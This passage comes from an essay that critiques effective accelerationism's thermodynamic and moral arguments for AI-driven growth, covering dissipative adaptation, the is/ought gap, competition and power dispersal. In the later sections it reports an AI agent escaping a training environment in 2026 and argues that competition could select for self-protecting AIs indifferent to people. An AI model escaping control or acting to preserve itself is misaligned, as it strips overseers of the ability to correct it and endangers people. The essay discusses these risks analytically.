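Perunov and colleagues illustrate the formula with a particle that sits between two identical hollows, separated from each by a barrier. Without an outside force, the particle is equally likely to hop left or right. An outside force then raises and lowers the left barrier and the left hollow together, so the climb back out of the left hollow never gets easier.

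If each barrier is normally 10 kT high, their equations predict that a hop to the left is about 27 times more likely than a hop to the right, averaged over a full cycle. A typical leftward hop also releases 5 kT of heat, while a rightward hop releases none. The force helps the particle over the barrier, and once the energy has escaped as heat, it can't help the particle return. The more likely hop releases more heat here because the physicists chose the force so that the chances of return were equal.

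Their second example is closer to evolution. Two kinds of particle copy themselves, one faster than the other. Among outcomes with roughly the same total population, and so roughly the same chance of reversal, the most likely are those in which the faster kind has taken over. These outcomes have also produced the most entropy.

Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that this winner was obvious beforehand. They wanted to show that a thermodynamic description gives the same result. But they had to assume that the particles copy themselves and that one kind does it faster, so the example doesn't establish Verdon and bayeslord's claim that evolution follows from thermodynamics.

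Even where dissipation shapes an outcome, it may not continue. A wine glass can absorb energy from a singer's note until it shatters, but the shards absorb very little. *Stochastic paths controlling speed and dissipation* (2021) also uses a model of self-assembly to show that greater speed doesn't always mean greater dissipation. So a faster-growing civilization would not necessarily produce more entropy for what it builds.

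### Trees, Mercury and black holes

The pseudonymous writer dr_s tested the e/acc version of the idea in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 December 2023. dr_s finds no mistake in England's derivation but doubts that it predicts much about life or civilization.

If a tree and its soil were inside a barrier that only radiation could cross, the leaves would turn some of the sunlight into sugar and the rest into heat. The tree would later burn the sugar, which turns that energy into heat too. Without the tree, the sunlight would heat the soil directly and the total dissipation would be about the same, so dissipation gives the tree almost no advantage over bare soil. This estimate ignores reflection. A forest is darker than pale sand and absorbs more light, but dark rock would too.

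Mercury receives between 0.7 and 1.5 times as much sunlight in total as Earth, depending on where it is in its orbit, yet it has no known life. Its radius is 0.38 times Earth's, so it catches sunlight over about a seventh of the area, but it gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much per square metre. The chemistry possible on each planet matters far more than the amount of sunlight, and it enters England's formula through terms that nobody can calculate for a whole planet.

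Verdon could reply that life finds energy that would otherwise stay locked up. He told Fridman that people produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass because they seek out available energy and burn it. dr_s accepts that nuclear reactors do this, since they split uranium that would otherwise stay whole. Burning coal only releases sunlight that plants stored millions of years ago. But people built the first reactors in the 1940s, so reactors can't explain why intelligent life appeared. Verdon's reply also depends on Lotka's condition that some energy must still be untapped.

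If physics simply favoured whatever produced the most entropy, it would favour black holes over civilizations. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. By the standard formula, dropping a kilogram of sugar into a black hole as heavy as the Sun adds about 10^47 k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Burning the sugar adds about 4 × 10^27 k. dr_s does a similar calculation for bacteria and concludes that no number of generations could produce as much entropy as throwing their food into a realistic black hole.

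Verdon and bayeslord also write about following the "will of the universe", but England's formula requires an outside source of work and surroundings that absorb heat. Earth has both, because it receives sunlight and radiates heat into cold space. The observable universe has no known outside source of work, so it can only use up the available energy it already has. England's mechanism could still operate in many places inside it.

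Time is another limit. Even where a state with more life would dissipate more in the long run, matter may first have to escape a lifeless state to reach it. As dr_s points out, that will never happen in practice if it takes an event as unlikely as two bacteria merging back into one.

### Beads and robots

Some results fit England's idea. Dilip Kondepudi and colleagues put 40 metal beads in oil under a high voltage, and the beads tended to form branching chains that dissipated energy faster than the random arrangement they started from. In a simulation by Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England, particles that formed and broke bonds under a rhythmic force came to resonate with it, and the extra work they absorbed helped stabilize them.

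England's later experiments with robots support a different rule. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues put small robots with flapping arms inside a ring. A robot could not travel on its own, but the robots could push one another around. In most arrangements the pushes knocked them about at random, a condition the researchers call high rattling. In a few arrangements the pushes produced a regular pattern of movement, and the robots spent much more of their time in these.

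Rattling measures how randomly the driving force moves things around, so an arrangement can have low rattling whether it dissipates a lot of energy or a little. The researchers could use rattling to predict which arrangements would last. When they changed the pattern of arm movements, the robots settled into a different dance.

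## Whether what physics favours is good, and whether it is inevitable

Even if physics favoured civilizations that capture ever more energy, Verdon and bayeslord would still need to explain why people ought to help such civilizations. They also treat attempts to hold growth back as futile, which makes it harder to see why anyone needs to help.

### From "is" to "ought"

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The e/acc argument starts from the claim that some futures are more likely than others and ends with advice to work towards the more likely ones. This step depends on a further premise, that whatever physics makes more likely is worth promoting.

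A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* attacked that premise with a story about a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but advises against it. The doctor says it is the "will of the universe" that she die and that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body feed younger living things. He spends the rest of the visit explaining how nitrogen returns to the soil. His science may be correct, but it gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

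Verdon doesn't always defer to what physics favours either. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, he argued that an accelerating civilization could protect itself from asteroids. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs would, within minutes, turn at least as much energy into heat as humanity uses in several centuries, so if the goal were to produce entropy, nobody should stop it.

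A defender of e/acc can reply that the goal is to expand life, which captures energy to maintain itself, and that diseases and asteroids hinder this. That gives the doctor a reason to treat a patient with productive years ahead of her, but little reason to treat a woman of ninety. It also makes the argument depend on the moral premise that expanding life is good, and thermodynamics can at most suggest how to pursue that goal.

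Adams and Hoffman (2024) put a harder version of the problem to Verdon in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, pointing out that cancer also grows. A tumour is alive, takes in energy, multiplies faster than the tissue around it and varies enough for selection to act on. e/acc's best answer is that a tumour doesn't last, because it dies with the patient. Verdon told Hsu that he wants to maximize how long civilization holds together, and a tumour fails by that standard. But then growth is good only when the larger system survives it, and people who worry about uncontrolled AI fear that it would not.

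### Energy as a measure of progress

Verdon defends his standard most fully by comparing it with its main rival, hedonic utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize pleasure and minimize suffering. He associates this view with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose name e/acc plays on. He objects that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of an organism's chances of survival, and that chasing pleasure leads to slot machines, addictive videos and drugs. He also argues that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics, whereas captured energy is. So he prefers to measure progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the logarithm of the energy they use.

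The slot machines are a difficulty for hedonic utilitarians, and many philosophers reject the view for similar reasons. But a person whose damaged nerve hurts constantly without shortening her life is a problem for Verdon's account of pain. By his account, a painkiller would only correct a faulty signal, while she would say the point was to end the pain. Precise measurement also doesn't make a quantity valuable, just as being able to measure the mass of planets doesn't make heavier planets better.

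Hsu illustrated the energy standard with alien visitors who find that humanity's descendants now capture half of the Sun's output, about ten trillion times what people use today. The visitors would give the same score to a free civilization and to one that ran on slavery if both captured the same energy. Verdon plainly doesn't think the two are equally good. He told Hsu that he would rather die than let a world government use a single dominant AI to control everyone. He argued that such a world would stagnate, but he also objected on grounds other than energy, calling it "no way to live".

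His standards can also conflict with one another. Besides energy capture and persistence, Verdon wants more intelligence, which he calculates as

total intelligence = power used × intelligence per watt

A civilization that uses 10 terawatts and gets 10 units of intelligence from each watt has five times as much intelligence as one that uses 20 terawatts and gets 1 unit from each. Ranking them by intelligence therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by energy use. If both have the same fixed stock of fuel, the first will also last twice as long. Verdon's company is trying to raise intelligence per watt, and he hopes for a 10,000-fold increase, so he clearly cares about more than energy capture. A person then has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another, and physics doesn't determine that.

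### What competition rewards

Many AI-safety writers object that competition selects for power, which need not come with anything people value. They usually assume what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that a mind can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. If so, the civilization that captures the most energy might consist of AIs indifferent to people.

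Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests everything it gains and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a tenth of its gains on hospitals and concerts for people, and grows by 9%. After 100 years the second group holds about 29% of the total, and after 500 years about 1%. Its shrinking share need not hurt anyone while there is unclaimed energy to expand into, because the second group is still growing. The danger comes when supplies run short and the first group can take what it wants.

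Verdon's reply relies on markets. He told Hsu that capitalism turns self-interest into "emergent altruism", because a company has to offer something that others want. In his 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had also argued that people cooperate far more when the economy is growing than when they have to divide a shrinking pie. These are good reasons to expect trade between parties who need each other, but one party can stop needing the other. Horses were valuable to farmers until tractors replaced them. Farming then grew and used more energy, while most working horses disappeared. People are in a better position than horses because they own property and make laws, but that protects them only if much more capable AIs continue to respect their property and laws.

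Verdon also thinks his opponents project human greed onto machines. He said current AIs have little or no interest in their own survival, since they start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down. He compared them to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories. He acknowledged that this could change, and warned that humans who want to destroy machines might then provoke the war they fear.

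That may fairly describe many AIs in use, but it fits badly with the rest of his theory. Verdon holds that every system does what helps it persist, and that the systems that do this best will prevail. If he is right, competition should eventually produce AIs that protect themselves, whatever the first ones are like. His advice not to antagonize them may still be sensible, but following it would not guarantee that they would be friendly.

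### "Zombies" and attachment to the human form

Verdon and bayeslord address the possibility that machines with no inner life will dominate the future. They suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, and they tell readers not to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence because, they say, these would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones.

Evolution produced conscious humans, so consciousness probably does something useful or comes along with something that does. But evolution might have found only one of several routes to intelligence, just as flapping is only one way to fly. A philosophical zombie, which behaves exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing, would compete just as well as that person. Unconscious beings would be at a disadvantage only if consciousness improved behaviour in a way that no unconscious mechanism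 could match, and Verdon and bayeslord give no evidence that it does.

Even if they are right, conscious AIs could still be cruel or indifferent, as conscious people sometimes are. The reassurance also makes sense only if consciousness is valuable in itself, because if energy capture were all that mattered, a universe full of zombies would be no cause for concern.

Verdon and bayeslord respond to the worry that conscious AIs might replace people by calling attachment to the human form parochial. They predict that people will one day see this attachment as they now see the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. They add that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its own offshoots.

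This is partly persuasive, because a mind made of silicon could matter morally, and many people who fear AI agree. But astronomers gave up the Earth-centred picture because it was false, whereas a parent who wants her children to survive isn't making a mistake about their place in the universe. The argument about ancestors also looks different from the ancestors' point of view, since a Neanderthal who foresaw modern humans would have had good reason to worry, even if a splendid civilization followed.

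Verdon was more conciliatory in 2026. He hoped for a partnership in which AI helps people live longer and become more intelligent. He expected some humans to merge with machines, some to alter their genes and some to do neither, and he expected this last group to become gradually less fit and die out. He said he was at peace with all these paths.

### Dispersed power against central control

Verdon's most practical argument is that the alternative to competition is worse. To stop dangerous AI everywhere, a government would have to watch every large computer in the world, including those in basements. That much authority would attract people who want power for its own sake, and anyone who corrupted it would control everything. He thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability, because a party with much stronger AI could predict and manipulate everyone else. He wants open-source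 models, personal AIs that people own, and legal protection for owning computing power, modelled on the Second Amendment to the US Constitution.

People who distrust AI companies and governments have good reason to take this seriously. But dispersing power also gives more people dangerous tools. If each holder of a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, ten holders produce about a 1% chance of at least one misuse, and a thousand produce about 63%. Verdon answers that better AI will also strengthen defences. That may work for software, where a patch can reach millions of machines in a day, but a new vaccine takes much longer than a virus to reach people.

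Dispersed power may keep any one AI from dominating, but it also preserves the competition that rewards growth over everything else. And acceleration doesn't reliably disperse power. Verdon complained to Hsu that Anthropic had models its rivals could not match, a gap that opened in a lightly regulated market.

He told his interviewers that he used to favour pure decentralization but now sees a need for balance, with the centre making a few broad choices, as a central bank does when it sets an interest rate. He still prefers no AI regulation for now. Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, who debated him in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, shares his fear of concentrated power. Buterin's alternative, d/acc, calls for more careful acceleration that also guards against loss of control.

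### Certain, or only likely

Verdon told Fridman in 2023 that he didn't think slowing down was an option. In 2026 he called progress "inevitable" and said people don't have the power to stop it. In the same interview he said the world is far more steerable than people think. He also said his side had won the fight over regulation, at least for now, and that the outcomes would have been very bad if nobody had fought it.

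It is hard to hold all of these views at once. Growth isn't certain if regulation could stop it, and if it is certain, advocating for it makes no difference.

Verdon responds that physics determines only how likely an outcome is. He told Fridman that the future will be better "statistically", and that people who believe in a better future and in their power to create it make it more likely. He calls such self-fulfilling beliefs "hyperstition". He argues that pessimism works the same way, so people obsessed with AI doom help to bring it about.

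This reply is consistent. If physics made growth 90% likely and a movement raised that to 95%, the movement would have accomplished something. But a movement for restraint could lower it to 80%, so Verdon can no longer tell his opponents that resistance is pointless. He has to persuade them that growth is good, which is a question of values. These percentages are invented, since nobody can calculate such odds for a civilization.

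Worrying about an outcome can help cause it. Verdon's examples include researchers who study dangerous viruses and accidentally release one, and AI-safety advocates whose vivid picture of human-level AI inspired company founders to build it. In both cases, the worry had its effect through what people did, so whether worry about AI is harmful depends on what the worriers do. Engineers, for example, constantly think about bridges collapsing, and this helps them build sturdier ones.

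Verdon has a second argument for inevitability, which he sums up as "accelerate or die". Hsu described a world split into two regions, one that slows AI down and one that races ahead, and predicted that the second would dominate. Verdon added that even if the United States and China agreed to pause, both would secretly continue because the benefits are too great. This argument is about trust and inspection rather than thermodynamics, and the historical record is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and kept a huge secret programme, but countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

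At least one AI company slowed down for a while in 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment. In late November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to capability and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. They did not name a first limit or anyone to enforce it. They also said that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", a disadvantage Verdon would expect. It is not yet clear that anyone can sustain a slowdown.

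Limiting AI capability also need not mean limiting energy use. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) calls this kind of score an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Capability, whether judged by this score or by those skills, is different from energy use, and if Verdon's company does raise intelligence per watt, models could become more capable without using more electricity. Cheaper intelligence may still lead people to use so much more of it that total energy use rises. But even if a law of nature favoured energy capture, a government could limit capability without capping electricity, or let energy use grow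 while restricting the most dangerous systems.

### Majaca's political critique

If growth is partly a choice, somebody makes that choice and somebody suffers the consequences. Majaca (2026) argues in *How Much Fascism in the Maximum Power Principle?* that Lotka and Odum's way of thinking helps to hide this. She writes about two practices, which she calls counting and clearing. Counting reduces everything to quantities of energy, and clearing removes people from land so that others can exploit it. She does not discuss e/acc by name.

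Her history includes facts that most accounts of the principle omit. Lotka worked for many years as a statistician at the insurer Metropolitan Life. With his colleague Louis Dublin he wrote *The Money Value of a Man*, which estimated what a life was worth from expected earnings and the risk of death. In 1954, Howard Odum and his brother Eugene studied a coral reef at Enewetak Atoll for the US Atomic Energy Commission. They estimated how much the whole reef community produced and consumed by measuring how much oxygen the water gained by day and lost by night as it crossed the reef. The US Navy had removed the islanders seven years earlier to make way for nuclear tests, and they nearly starved on the atoll where the Navy put them.

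Majaca regards Lotka's insurance work and his evolutionary theory as one idea at two scales, but Lotka joined the insurer in 1924, two years after his papers on the theory. She also argues that the Odums' measurements were accurate because the islanders were absent. People fishing the reef would certainly have complicated its energy budget, but the oxygen method would still have worked.

From this history she infers that the principle underlies a kind of fascism, in which "energy predators" seize what remains as supplies run short. Her examples include the US abduction of Venezuela's president in 2026 and Donald Trump's demand for Greenland. The evidence for this is much thinner. States seized land and fuel long before 1922, as she acknowledges, and she doesn't show that any of these decisions drew on Lotka or Odum. She also says that the system that wins under Odum's principle is the one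 that burns the most, but his principle concerns useful power. Odum wanted societies to use less energy as fuel ran short.

Her point about what counts as unused is stronger. She compares Lotka's phrase "an unutilized residue of matter and available energy" with John Locke's view that uncultivated land in America was "waste", which colonists used to dismiss the claims of the people living there. Lotka was describing a condition for natural selection, and his argument doesn't justify taking anyone's land. But anyone who turns his description into a goal has to decide which matter and energy are unused. A valley that feeds a few hundred herders captures very little energy by Verdon's measure, and covering it with solar panels and data centres would raise the total even if the herders had nowhere to go.
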